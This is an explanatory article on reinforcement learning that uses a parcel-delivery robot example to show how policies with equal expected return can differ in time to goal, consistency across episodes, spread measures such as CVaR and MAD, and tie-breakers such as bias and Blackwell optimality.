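# Comparing reinforcement-learning policies with equal average return: speed, consistency and continued exploration

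## What expected return measures and what it leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Training produces a policy, a rule that specifies which action to take in each situation, or the probability of taking each one. Researchers usually rank policies by expected return, the average total reward a policy earns per run. Of two policies with the same expected return, one may reach its goal in half the time, fail less often, or keep trying alternatives that the other has dropped.

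### The basic vocabulary

Suppose a robot carries parcels from an office building's mail room to people's desks, across a floor divided into a grid of squares. At each step, the robot's state consists of its square, its battery charge and whether it is holding a parcel. It takes an action, such as moving one square north or east, waiting, or putting the parcel down. It then enters a new state and receives a reward, which is a single number. In the simplest version, the reward is 10 when the parcel arrives and 0 at every other step.

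A deterministic policy names one action for each state, while a stochastic policy gives each available action a probability. An episode, or rollout, is one complete run, from the mail room until the robot delivers the parcel or the attempt fails. The return is the total reward of that episode:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward after the first action, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 1, a delivery adds 10 to the return whenever it happens. With γ = 0.99, it adds 9.51 if it comes on the sixth step and 8.95 on the twelfth. The examples below use γ = 1 unless stated otherwise.

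The action that earns the most immediate reward can lead to a lower return. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that serves as a flying base station for phone users. When its battery is low, it can stay above a crowd and collect a high reward, or leave to recharge, which lowers its immediate reward but may save the rest of the mission. A policy that maximises return can therefore send the drone to recharge.

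The expected return is the average of G over all the episodes a policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. Episodes vary because of conditions in the building, such as people in the way or a locked door, and because of any random choices in the policy. With a real robot, testers can only estimate this average from a finite number of episodes, so "tied" in practice often means "too close to tell apart".

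### Why so many policies tie

Suppose the desk stands three squares east and three squares north of the mail room, with open floor between them. The shortest trip takes six moves, which the robot can order in 20 ways. A discount factor below 1 makes only the shortest trips optimal, but all 20 of these routes still have the same return.

The value of an action in a given state is the expected return from taking it now and acting as well as possible afterwards. An action is optimal if no other action in that state has a higher value. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that a policy is optimal if and only if it assigns probability only to optimal actions. In nine squares of the open floor, both "north" and "east" are optimal. This allows 2⁹, or 512, deterministic optimal policies, and a policy may also mix the two moves in any proportion,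 so there are infinitely many optimal policies. The exact probabilities that a policy assigns to tied actions normally give no information about the reward behind it.

Ties in expected return matter because the tied policies can differ in more than the order of their turns. *CAMEO* (2022), which proposes a way to generate many optimal policies for one task, points out that one optimal policy may take more risk than another and finish faster. A user could then pick the policy whose risk and speed suit the job.

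### Three pairs of tied policies

Two policies both deliver the parcel every time and earn a reward of 10, but one takes 6 steps and the other takes 12 because it goes by way of the kitchen. Both have an expected return of 10 because the discount factor γ is 1 and there is no penalty for each step. They differ in time to goal, which is the number of steps, or the clock time, that a policy needs to reach the goal.

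**A sure 8.5 or a likely 10.** Suppose the designer sets a reward of 8.5 for leaving the parcel at a reception counter and 10 for taking it to the recipient's desk. The way to the desk passes a door that staff lock unpredictably 15% of the time, and a robot that finds it locked fails and earns 0. The policy that always uses the counter earns 8.5 in every episode. The policy that always tries the door earns 10 with probability 0.85 and 0 otherwise, so its expected return is also 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 0 = 8.5. Over a thousand parcels the totals will be close, but the counter policy delivers every parcel and the door policy fails to deliver about 150. The two policies differ in consistency across episodes, meaning how little a fixed policy's results vary when it is run many times. *Beyond Expected Return* (2023) calls this property "policy reproducibility" and defines it as the spread of the policy's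 returns, which can be measured in several ways.

The uneven policy is also harder to compare with other policies. Its average over 100 test deliveries will usually fall between about 7.8 and 9.2, so a tester with that much data could not distinguish it from a policy whose true average was half a point lower.

Two corridors lead to the desk, equally long and equally safe. One policy always takes the left corridor, and the other picks left or right with equal probability. Both deliver every time, in the same number of steps, for a return of 10, so they also tie on speed and consistency. They differ in how much they vary their actions, which bears on residual exploration, or how much an agent still departs from its best known course after it has found a good strategy. In this building the departures don't lower the return. In most tasks they do, and the kinds of exploration differ in what the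 agent gains from them.

### Episodes, training runs and learning

"Consistency" can also describe how similar an algorithm's results are across training runs, rather than how similar one policy's results are across episodes. Suppose the same algorithm is trained ten times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance events in training) and produces five policies that always deliver and five that never do. Each policy is consistent across episodes, but the algorithm is inconsistent across training runs. If it instead produced ten nearly identical policies that each succeed 85% of the time, the algorithm would be consistent across runs, but each policy's results would vary between episodes. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) provides one set of measures across training runs and another across rollouts of a fixed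 policy. Someone choosing an algorithm to train needs the first set, while someone about to install a finished policy in a building mostly needs the second.

Published scores often mix differences between training runs with chance in the episodes. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separated them on a small grid-world task in which an agent has 32 steps to pick up a red ball. The study covered 30 training runs each of two types of neural network, one with a memory and one without. Reveron-Fonseca then fixed the weights of every finished network and replayed it three more times on the same 64 maps, with fresh random draws for its actions. Any change between replays of one network therefore came from chance in the episodes.

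The network with a memory succeeded on 84% of the maps on average, and the network without one on 59%. For both, the standard deviation between training runs was more than 8 percentage points. But in a single evaluation, chance in the episodes accounted for 16% of the variance between runs for the network with a memory and 37% for the one without, so part of what looked like uneven training was luck in the test. A yes-or-no verdict on whether a run had "acquired" the task was even less reliable. Replaying the same saved networks changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 runs with a memory. These figures come from one task and two small networks and will differ in other settings, but replaying fixed weights takes little compute and can be done in any of them.

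Replays of this kind use a frozen policy, one that no longer learns. The value of a policy's randomness also depends on whether the policy is frozen. While the coin-tossing robot is still learning, each toss gives it evidence about the corridors. Once it is frozen, the coin is part of its fixed behaviour, and nothing that happens in either corridor changes the next trip.

Suppose two frozen policies and two learning agents all average a return of 10 while the left and right corridors are both open. The left corridor then closes permanently, and any robot that enters it fails. The frozen policy that always goes left now earns 0, and the frozen policy that chooses by coin toss averages 5, indefinitely. A learning agent that still tries both corridors can learn to go right and average 10 again. If a learning agent has stopped trying the right corridor, its returns collapse, and it gets no new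 evidence about that corridor until something makes the agent try it again.

### A flaw in the reward, or a matter left open

A reward function that gives the same reward for a delivery in 6 steps as for one in 12 may be a mistake. The designer forgot to include time if the parcels hold medicine for someone who is waiting, but left it out on purpose if they hold stationery that isn't needed until tomorrow. The reward function is the same in both cases, so inspecting it won't show which one applies.

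The same ambiguity arises when people teach robots by demonstration. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) treats the reward as a weighted sum of features of the robot's path. In its example, a user teaches a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee across a table that also holds a laptop and an apple. The user steers carefully round the laptop but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to a person. The demonstrations give little reliable information about the person or the apple, because the user cares about the person but taught this badly, while the apple has no bearing on the task. The system therefore sets the weight on the apple near zero, leaves the weight on the person open, and asks the user to choose between two paths that differ in their distance from the person. In simulation, this starting point beat a standard method of choosing questions by up to 30.8%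 when the system could ask only a few. Policies with equal average return could be handled in a similar way, by showing the designer both and asking whether the difference matters.

If a difference between policies with equal return matters, the obvious remedy is to change the reward. A small penalty per step is enough to favour speed, but consistency is harder to reward. Suppose a robot can take either of two corridors in an office, and the staff don't mind which it uses as long as it is always the same one, so that they know where to expect it. An ordinary reward is Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, not on what the robot did yesterday. If such a reward makes "always left" and "always right" both optimal, then both actions are optimal at the junction, and so is choosing between them at random. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024)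 proves the general result and gives "always go in the same direction" as a task that no such reward can express.

A designer who wants an unpredictable robot, perhaps for security rounds, also cannot write a Markov reward under which tossing the coin is the only optimal policy, because each fixed choice would score just as well. A designer who wants regularity can reward the left corridor slightly more, but this adds a preference that nobody had. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a task as a set of acceptable behaviours and prove that Markov rewards can capture many such sets, but not all. Even a careful designer therefore cannot express some differences between tied policies through a Markov reward, and anyone who cares about those differences has to measure them separately from the return.

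### Identical behaviour, different insides

Speed, consistency and exploration are all properties of behaviour, and measuring behaviour also misses some differences between policies. In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, networks that start from different random weights or receive their data in a different order often end up almost equally accurate. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the models may still differ in ways that overall scores do not capture.

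Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, looked for a strict version of the effect, in which policies behave identically and differ only internally, whereas policies with equal average return usually take different actions or visit different states. They used a simulated taxi that must complete five passenger jobs without running out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy and trained 100 neural networks to imitate it, using the same data but different random seeds. Because chance affects any single taxi run, they constructed every state each network could reach, and every transition between those states, with a model checker, which is software that works out exact probabilities from a formal description of the environment.

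Of the 100 networks, 82 had identical results, each completing the five jobs with probability 1. The researchers then ranked the ten inputs by how strongly each one influenced a network's choices. Fuel ranked second and the taxi's horizontal position third for some networks, and the order was reversed for others. They also gave more jobs to five of these networks with different rankings. The table shows the probability that each network completed them all.

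| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |

Gross and colleagues interpret this as internal differences appearing when conditions change, but a narrower interpretation is safer. The exact match covered only the states that a taxi can reach in a five-job run, and the networks chose differently in the new states that a sixth job leads to. The study did not test whether the importance rankings predict which network fails first, so the rankings may have little to do with the failures. Either way, no number of five-job test runs could have distinguished network 2 from network 3, whether the tester recorded return, time to goal, spread of results or variety of actions.

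## Theory: when the reward notices how long a policy takes

In the mail-room example, a robot that took 6 steps and one that took 12 earned the same return because the only reward was a fixed prize for delivery. A designer can bring time into the reward in several ways, but not all of them separate fast policies from slow ones. Discounting also raises the score of policies that arrive at irregular times.

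### Four rewards for the same trip

Three example policies always reach the desk. Policy A takes exactly 10 steps. Policy B takes either 5 or 15, with equal probability, so it also averages 10. Policy C takes exactly 20. T is the number of steps a trip takes.

In the simplest design, the robot receives a single prize of 1 on the step after it arrives, with no discount. The expected return is then the probability of arriving, so all three policies score 1. Developers often train language models on mathematics this way, with a checking program that gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. As Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues point out in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the expected return is the model's accuracy, however long it reasons.

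Under a discount factor γ below 1, arriving after T steps is worth γ^T. With γ = 0.9, policy A scores 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 and policy C scores 0.122.

With a penalty of 1 per step, an episode that takes T steps to reach the goal has a return of −T, so a policy's expected return is the negative of its average time to goal. This works only if the robot can't end the episode by failing. A robot that falls down the stairs on its third step would score −3, which is better than A's −10. Designers therefore add a reward for success or a large penalty for failure, and its size determines how many steps of delay are as bad as one failure. A robot that wanders forever collects penalties without limit. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) gives the standard conditions for these problems, which are called stochastic shortest path problems. At least one policy must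 reach the end with certainty from every state, and every policy that doesn't must have a total reward of minus infinity from some state. Under these conditions, an optimal policy always reaches the end.

In the last design, the episode never ends. The robot stays at the desk and earns 1 on every step after it arrives, and its score is the average reward per step over the infinite run. A delay of 10 or 20 steps doesn't change that average, so all three policies score 1.

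| Reward design | A: always 10 steps | B: 5 or 15 steps | C: always 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prize, no discount | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Single prize, discount factor 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.398 | 0.122 |
| Penalty of 1 per step | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| Average reward per step for ever | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row would change if the robot earned a prize of 1 for each delivery and began a new trip immediately after. The average reward would then be 1 divided by the mean trip length, which is 0.1 for A and B and 0.05 for C. Average reward therefore separates fast policies from slow ones when the task repeats, but not when the robot makes one trip and then stays put.

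### Why discounting rewards irregular arrival

Policies A and B take equally long on average, but B's average discounted prize is higher. Arriving after 5 steps is worth 0.590 and arriving after 15 is worth 0.206, which averages 0.398, compared with 0.349 for A. Arriving five steps earlier than A adds 0.242, while arriving five steps later subtracts only 0.143. For any discount factor γ between 0 and 1, γ^T falls steeply at first and then flattens out, so any spread of arrival times scores higher on average than a fixed arrival at the same average time.

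To express the advantage in steps, we can solve 0.9^t = 0.398, which gives t ≈ 8.7. Policy B therefore ties with a policy that always takes about 8.7 steps. The advantage shrinks as the discount factor approaches 1, and at γ = 0.99 policy B ties with a policy that always takes 9.87 steps.

Economists call a reward that arrives at a random time a time lottery. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) notes that standard discounting theory predicts that people will gamble on timing, whereas many experimental subjects prefer a certain date. But *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) reports many risk-seeking subjects across the experiments it reviews, and substantial differences among 80 students in one of them.

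Discounting does not have to bring this taste for gambling with it. Mu and colleagues study preferences that stay the same when an independent delay is added to both options. They prove that every such preference replaces the random time T with an equivalent fixed time, built from the formula

K(T) = (1/a) log E[e^(aT)]

where E is the average over episodes, or from a weighted average of such terms with different values of a. Ordinary discounting at 0.9 corresponds to a = −0.105 and gives 8.7 steps for policy B. As a approaches 0, the formula becomes the plain average of 10, which is how a step penalty treats B. With a = +0.105 the answer is 11.3 steps, so irregular arrival now counts against the policy. A designer could produce this last ranking by making the penalty for each step about 11% larger than the one before, although the robot's state would then have to include a clock.

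An agent's attitudes to delay and risk can also be set separately. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) gives a grid-world example with three levels of risk aversion and two discount functions. One function shrinks rewards by the same proportion at every step, while the other discounts more steeply at first and less steeply later. Each of the six combinations has a different optimal plan. Switching to the second function leads a risk-neutral agent to take an earlier gamble and a risk-averse one to wait for a safe, distant reward.

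### How strong the discount should be

Too strong a discount can favour a fast policy over a more reliable one. Ayoub and colleagues describe a choice between a policy that finishes in 2 steps but sometimes fails and slower policies that always succeed. If the quick policy succeeds 90% of the time and the best reliable one averages 3.25 steps, the quick policy scores higher at any discount factor below about 0.919, and the reliable one scores higher at any factor above it.

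They also show what happens close to 1. Let ε = 1 − γ, let p be the probability of success, and let L be the average number of steps in successful episodes. If the prize arrives with the final step, the expected return is approximately

p × (1 − ε(L − 1))

with an error no larger than a constant times ε². When ε is small enough, no saving in time can make up for a lower success rate. Among policies that succeed equally often, the one with the shorter average path wins. The spread of arrival times enters only through terms in ε² and beyond, which is why B's advantage almost vanishes at 0.99.

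Ayoub and colleagues tested this on language models, treating each token (a word or part of a word) of reasoning as a step. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, discounting cut the average response of Qwen2.5 7B from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91.1%. Responses from Llama 3 8B became 13% shorter, also with almost no change in accuracy. Accuracy held up partly because they tried several discounts and kept the one that gave the shortest responses without lowering accuracy in training. In a sweep on a smaller model, stronger discounts kept shortening the responses but could reduce accuracy. When they discounted the whole response instead of the reasoning alone, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5% to 1%, because the model sometimes left out formatting that the checker required or dropped zeros from long numbers.

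Too strong a discount can also keep an agent from ever going after a larger but distant reward. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) describes an agent that can stay where it is for a tiny reward per step, or walk H steps to a place that pays 1 per step forever. Staying has the higher discounted return whenever the tiny reward exceeds γ^H. With a reward of 0.01 and a walk of 100 steps, the agent does better to stay at any discount factor below 0.955. With a walk of 1,000 steps, that threshold rises to 0.995. A discount factor that suits one building may therefore be too low for a larger one.

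### Gain and bias

Researchers who want to avoid choosing a discount factor often use the average reward per step, which they call the gain. For a policy that receives rewards R₁, R₂ and so on,

gain = the limit, as N grows, of E[R₁ + … + R_N] / N

The gain describes where a policy settles and leaves out how it got there. Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes*, consider gain-optimal policies poorly suited to practice for this reason, and add that a problem can have many of them. A second quantity, the bias, measures the reward that a policy gains or loses on the way:

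bias = the long-run total of E[R_t − gain]

For policies that never settle into a steady pattern, mathematicians take an averaged version of this limit.

To see what the bias measures, suppose the delivery robot earns 0 on each step before it reaches the desk and 1 on each step afterwards. If it takes T steps to arrive, it collects N − T over N steps. Its average reward per step is 1 − T/N, which approaches 1 as N grows. Every policy that is certain to arrive, and takes a finite number of steps on average, therefore has a gain of 1.

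The bias is the expected sum of the rewards after subtracting the gain of 1 from each. Each of the T steps before arrival contributes 0 − 1 = −1, and each later step contributes 1 − 1 = 0, so the total for an episode is −T. The bias in this task is therefore −E[T], the negative of the expected time to goal. Policies A and B have a bias of −10, and policy C has a bias of −20.

The total N − T is a special case of a formula in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025). Over N steps, the expected total reward of a bias-optimal policy equals N times the gain, plus the bias of the starting state, minus the expected bias of the final state. The last term is 0 once the robot has arrived.

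A policy is bias-optimal if it has the highest possible gain from every state and, among the policies that do, the highest bias. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) illustrates why the second condition helps with a two-state example in which every policy has a gain of −1, so all are gain-optimal, but only one is bias-optimal. Maximizing discounted return gives the same policy only if the discount factor is above 10/11 (about 0.909), a threshold that is hard to estimate when the environment is unknown.

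### Further tie-breakers

Bias doesn't settle every tie. Policies A and B have the same gain and the same bias, yet their discounted returns differ. In the version of the task that pays 1 per step after arrival, the discounted return is γ^T/(1 − γ). Writing ε for 1 − γ and expanding gives

1/ε − T + ε × T(T − 1)/2 − …

The first term is the gain divided by ε, the second is the bias, and the later terms approach zero as γ approaches 1. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same decomposition. At γ = 0.99, policy A's discounted return is 90.44, made up of 100 from the gain, −10 from the bias and 0.44 from the later terms.

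These terms provide a series of tie-breakers. Let V be a policy's expected discounted return from a given state. Denis defines a policy as n-discount optimal if, for every alternative policy and every starting state,

(V of this policy − V of the alternative) / (1 − γ)ⁿ

has a limit of at least 0 as γ approaches 1. The series starts at n = −1, which is the same as gain optimality. At n = 0 it is the same as bias optimality, and each higher n compares one more term among policies that tie on all the earlier ones.

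At n = 1, the tie-breaker compares the average of T(T − 1)/2 under each policy. This is 45 for A and 57.5 for B (the average of 10 and 105), so B ranks higher. When two policies have the same average time to goal, this tie-breaker ranks the one with the larger variance in arrival times higher.

A policy that is n-discount optimal for every n is called Blackwell optimal, after the mathematician David Blackwell. Equivalently, it has the highest discounted return at every discount factor γ close enough to 1. Such a policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) summarises the proof. Each policy's discounted return is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the returns of two policies either coincide everywhere or cross only finitely often, and the ranking stops changing after the last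 crossing.

Researchers often describe Blackwell optimality as the most selective of these criteria. It favours high success rates and short average times, but between A and B it selects B, so a hospital that wants deliveries at predictable times would need a separate measure of consistency.

### What algorithms can compute

If the environment is fully known, one method is to solve the tie-breaking equations in order. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that the number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but in 2023 they knew of no public implementation. They proposed a simpler method that uses standard software for discounted problems. Each problem has a threshold, the Blackwell discount factor, above which every policy that maximises discounted return is Blackwell optimal, so the software finds such a policy if the user sets γ above the threshold.

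That threshold can be extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives the tightest known general guarantees for problems with whole-number rewards and fractional transition probabilities. For a problem with 10 states, rewards no larger than 1 and probabilities in tenths, its formula guarantees Blackwell optimality only if γ is within about half a trillionth of 1. This is a worst-case bound, and many problems have a much lower threshold. But the paper also gives problems in which the gap between the threshold and 1 shrinks exponentially with the number of states, so no single discount factor below 1 is safe for all problems.

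Bias optimality can be much easier to reach, and it is enough for a designer who only wants the shortest average time to goal. If the same 10-state problem has deterministic transitions, their results guarantee a bias-optimal policy for any γ above about 0.9992.

Ties are harder to handle when an agent must estimate rewards and transitions from experience. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) describes two policies with long-run averages of 2 and 2 + θ, where θ is unknown. The first policy is better if θ is exactly 0, because it collects more reward early on, but the second is better if θ is even slightly above 0. No finite amount of noisy data can show that θ is exactly 0. The paper's algorithm therefore treats policies as tied when their estimated values are close enough, compares them on the next criterion, and tightens the threshold as data accumulate. The probability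 that it recommends a wrong policy falls towards zero for any chosen order of tie-breaker.

However, the agent can stop after a finite time with a stated level of confidence only if exactly one policy satisfies the optimality equations for gain and bias. The mail-room robot has 20 equally short routes, so its task doesn't meet this condition. The robot may be following an optimal route, but no amount of testing can certify that.

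Other methods go no further than optimising bias. Dewanto and Gallagher train a policy to maximise gain and, once that has levelled off, switch to maximising bias, using a mathematical barrier to keep the gain from falling. Their method assumes that every policy eventually settles into a single long-run pattern. Yu and Heidt drop that assumption and allow decisions that can't be undone, such as a robot descending a slope too steep to climb back up. One of their algorithms is designed to find nearly bias-optimal policies and requires knowledge of which states can follow which, but not of the probabilities. Work on risk-sensitive objectives is at an earlier stage, and *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) extends the basic concept to them.

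### Deadlines and exposure to hazards

Time to goal matters for safety when the task has a deadline. Suppose the parcel holds medicine that a patient needs within 12 steps. Policy A always arrives in time, and policy B is late on half its trips. If the limit is 8 steps, A is always late and B arrives in time on half its trips. The relevant measure is the probability of arriving by the deadline, which neither the average time nor the discounted return provides. A designer can encourage on-time arrival directly by giving the reward only for arrivals within the limit, as long as the robot's state includes the elapsed time.

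A slow policy may also spend longer in danger. Suppose each step carries an independent 0.1% risk of an accident, such as a collision with a trolley. The probability of at least one accident in T steps is 1 − 0.999^T, which is 4.9% for a 50-step trip and 18.1% for a 200-step trip. Two policies could earn the same undiscounted prize in accident-free tests and still differ this much in accident risk when used.

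The term 0.999^T is the same as a prize of 1 with a discount factor of 0.999. Reinhardt and colleagues explain that a discount factor of γ is equivalent to having no discount and a constant probability of 1 − γ that the process ends at each step, since the probability of surviving to step k is then γᵏ. A designer who knows the probability of ending can set the discount factor to match it. For a process that makes one decision an hour and has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, Reinhardt and colleagues calculate a discount factor of about 0.999998. A factor of 0.9 means that each step has a 10% chance of ending the task.

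This also explains why irregular arrival scores higher. Under a constant hazard, irregular trips are slightly safer. At 0.1% per step, a trip of exactly 100 steps carries a 9.5% risk, while one that takes 50 or 150 steps with equal probability carries 9.4%. Policy B's much larger advantage at γ = 0.9 is justified only if the hazard in the building is 10% per step. If the designer chose 0.9 because it made training faster, the advantage doesn't reflect a real hazard.

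A shorter route may carry more risk per step, which weakens the case for speed. A 50-step shortcut is as dangerous as the 200-step route once its risk reaches about 0.4% per step, four times that of the longer route. At 0.5%, the shortcut carries a 22.2% chance of an accident, against 18.1% for the longer route. The same trade-off appears in cliff walking, a standard test problem in which the shortest path runs along the edge of a drop. A robot may also be slow because it waits for a forklift to pass, which adds steps with almost no risk and avoids a very risky one.

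When the hazard varies from step to step, the probability of an accident is 1 minus the product of the chances of getting through each step safely. Calculating it requires a record of where the robot was at each step. The path-length and completion-time scores common in robot trials reflect only the number of steps, so they are a fair guide to exposure only when the routes are about equally dangerous per step and the danger ends on arrival.

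## Theory: equal averages with different spreads

Neither discounting nor a per-step penalty rewards consistency across episodes, so designers have to measure it separately. Common measures of consistency can rank the same two policies in opposite orders.

The counter and door policies from the mail-room example have the same average return but different spreads. The counter policy always earns 8.5, while the door policy earns 10 with probability 0.85 and 0 otherwise.

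### Measures of spread

The variance is the average squared distance between an episode's return G and the expected return:

Var(G) = E[(G − E[G])²] = E[G²] − (E[G])²

For the door policy, E[G²] is 0.85 × 100 = 85 and the square of the average is 72.25, so the variance is 12.75. The standard deviation is its square root, 3.57, which is in the same units as the return.

With episodes sorted from worst to best, the interquartile range is the return three quarters of the way up the list minus the return one quarter of the way up. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance between the episodes' returns and the median return, which is the one in the middle of the list. The door policy's returns at the one-quarter, halfway and three-quarter marks are all 10, so both measures are 0.

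Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over a chosen fraction of episodes with the lowest returns, such as the worst quarter. In 100 typical trips by the door policy, the worst 25 are 15 failures, which return 0, and 10 successes, which return 10, so the CVaR for the worst quarter is (15 × 0 + 10 × 10)/25 = 4.

The lower confidence bound combines average and spread in one score:

lower confidence bound = average − α × spread

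*Beyond Expected Return* recommends this score for comparing policies. Any measure of spread can go into the formula. The user chooses the number α, and can do so after testing because training doesn't depend on it. Setting α to 0 gives the expected return.

| Measure | Counter policy | Door policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 3.57 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 0 |
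| MAD | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 25% | 8.5 | 4 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 8.5 | 0 |
| Average − standard deviation | 8.5 | 4.93 |
| Average − MAD | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Median − MAD | 8.5 | 10 |

A lower confidence bound built on MAD or the interquartile range gives the two policies the same score for any α, although one of them fails on 15% of its trips. The result in the last row is worse, because replacing the average with the median, as *Beyond Expected Return* recommends when there are few test runs, puts the door policy ahead.

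MAD can also stand for *mean* absolute deviation, and some passages of the same paper use that name, although the paper's formula uses medians. The door policy's mean absolute deviation is 2.55, so readers need to know which formula was used for a reported MAD.

### When resistance to outliers helps

MAD and the interquartile range don't reflect the failures because they are designed to resist outliers. For a policy like this one, the interquartile range stays at 0 until the policy fails on a quarter of its trips, and the MAD until it fails on half.

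That resistance is useful when a test has few runs and some of them may be faulty. Suppose the counter policy makes 20 test deliveries, and a technician switches the robot off by mistake during one of them. The recorded returns are nineteen scores of 8.5 and one of 0. Their standard deviation is 1.85, entirely because of the technician's mistake, while the MAD is still 0. Resistant measures also suit tasks in which returns vary smoothly and the tester wants to measure the ordinary variation, as in the walking-robot simulations described in a later section.

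However, the technician's mistake and a locked door look the same in a list of returns, so somebody has to look at the episode to find out which it was. Reporting the failure rate next to the MAD takes no extra work and would have revealed the door policy's failures immediately.

Small samples can also make the measures that do reflect failures misleading. The door policy has a 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, chance of succeeding on all ten test trips. About one tester in five would therefore record an average of 10, a standard deviation of 0 and a worst-quarter average of 10.

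### Where the spread comes from

Returns can vary because of chance in the world, such as the lock, and the policy's own random choices. They can also vary because episodes start in different states, sensors misread the surroundings, or motors don't do exactly what the policy commands. *Beyond Expected Return* adds noise in the reward signal and in the policy's parameters to this list.

Noise that affects all policies equally gives no reason to prefer one to another. For example, if a faulty sensor adds the same kind of random error to every reward, it adds the same amount of spread to the returns of all policies with episodes of equal length. A trade-off between average and consistency arises only where the noise affects some policies more than others, as the lock does.

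The source of the spread also determines what a designer can do about it. Suppose staff lock the door every evening at six, and 15% of trips start after that. The door policy still earns 10 in 85% of episodes and 0 in the rest, but now the start state explains all of the variance. In general,

variance = average variance within each start state + variance between the start states' averages

When the door is locked every evening, the variance within start states is 0 and the variance between them is 12.75. A robot with a clock could use the door by day and the counter in the evening, which would raise its average to 9.775 and cut its standard deviation to 0.54. The clock would not help if staff locked the door at unpredictable times.

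The same formula can separate out the variance caused by a policy's own randomness, such as a coin toss, if the toss takes the place of the start state. A policy that tosses a coin between a sure 10 and a sure 7 also averages 8.5, and its variance of 2.25 comes entirely from the coin. A policy that tosses a coin between the counter and the unpredictable door has a variance of 6.375, none of which comes from the coin, because both options average 8.5.

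### An equation for the second moment

Repeated test runs from the mail room estimate the spread from that starting point only. A step-by-step equation gives it for every state. Let J(s) be the expected return from state s, and let M(s) be the second moment, which is the average of the squared return. Suppose the reward r(s) depends only on the current state and there is no discount. The return from s is then r(s) + G′, where G′ is the return from the next state onwards. Squaring it gives

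G² = r(s)² + 2r(s)G′ + G′²

Let P(s′|s) be the probability that the next state is s′ under the policy. Averaging both sides gives

M(s) = r(s)² + 2r(s) × Σ P(s′|s) J(s′) + Σ P(s′|s) M(s′)

and the variance is M(s) − J(s)². With a discount factor γ, the middle term gains a factor of γ and the last term a factor of γ². Sobel derived the discounted version in 1982, and Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2013), in *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes*, extended it to tasks that end at a goal.

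Suppose a robot stands at a sticky door that opens with probability ½ on each try, and the robot receives a reward of −1 for each try. Its expected return J satisfies J = −1 + ½J, so J = −2. The second moment M of its return satisfies M = 1 + 2 × (−1) × ½ × (−2) + ½M = 3 + ½M, so M = 6. The variance is M − J² = 6 − 4 = 2.

Tamar and colleagues work with M because its equation is linear, which lets them adapt standard methods for learning expected returns. Sherstan, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods*, found a way to estimate the variance V directly. They use the surprise at each step,

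δ = r + γJ(s′) − J(s)

which is the amount by which a step turns out better or worse than expected. For the ordinary return, the equation is

V(s) = E[δ² + γ²V(s′)]

At the sticky door, a successful try gives a surprise of +1 and a failed try gives a surprise of −1. Both surprises square to 1, so V = 1 + ½V, which again gives V = 2.

Without a discount, the variance of the return is therefore the expected sum of the squared surprises along the episode. *UCB Momentum Q-learning* (2021) states a version of this result as the law of total variance. A designer can use it to see where in an episode the spread arises. The robot at the sticky door makes two tries on average, and each contributes 1 to the variance. In the mail-room example, the door policy's only surprise is at the lock. It is +1.5 with probability 0.85 and −8.5 with probability 0.15, which gives the whole variance of 12.75.

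The two methods agree once learning is complete, but they can differ before then. Sherstan and colleagues compared them on a chain of four states with random rewards, averaging 30 runs. When the learning rate for J was ten times the rate for M and V, M − J² fell well below zero before recovering, although a variance cannot be negative. The direct estimate rose smoothly to the correct value. With equal learning rates, the methods behaved alike.

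### Why low variance is hard to plan for

These equations evaluate a given policy. Finding a policy with low variance is a different problem, in which the best action can depend on the reward already received. A planner that maximises the average doesn't need to track that reward, because the best action is the one with the highest expected return from the current state.

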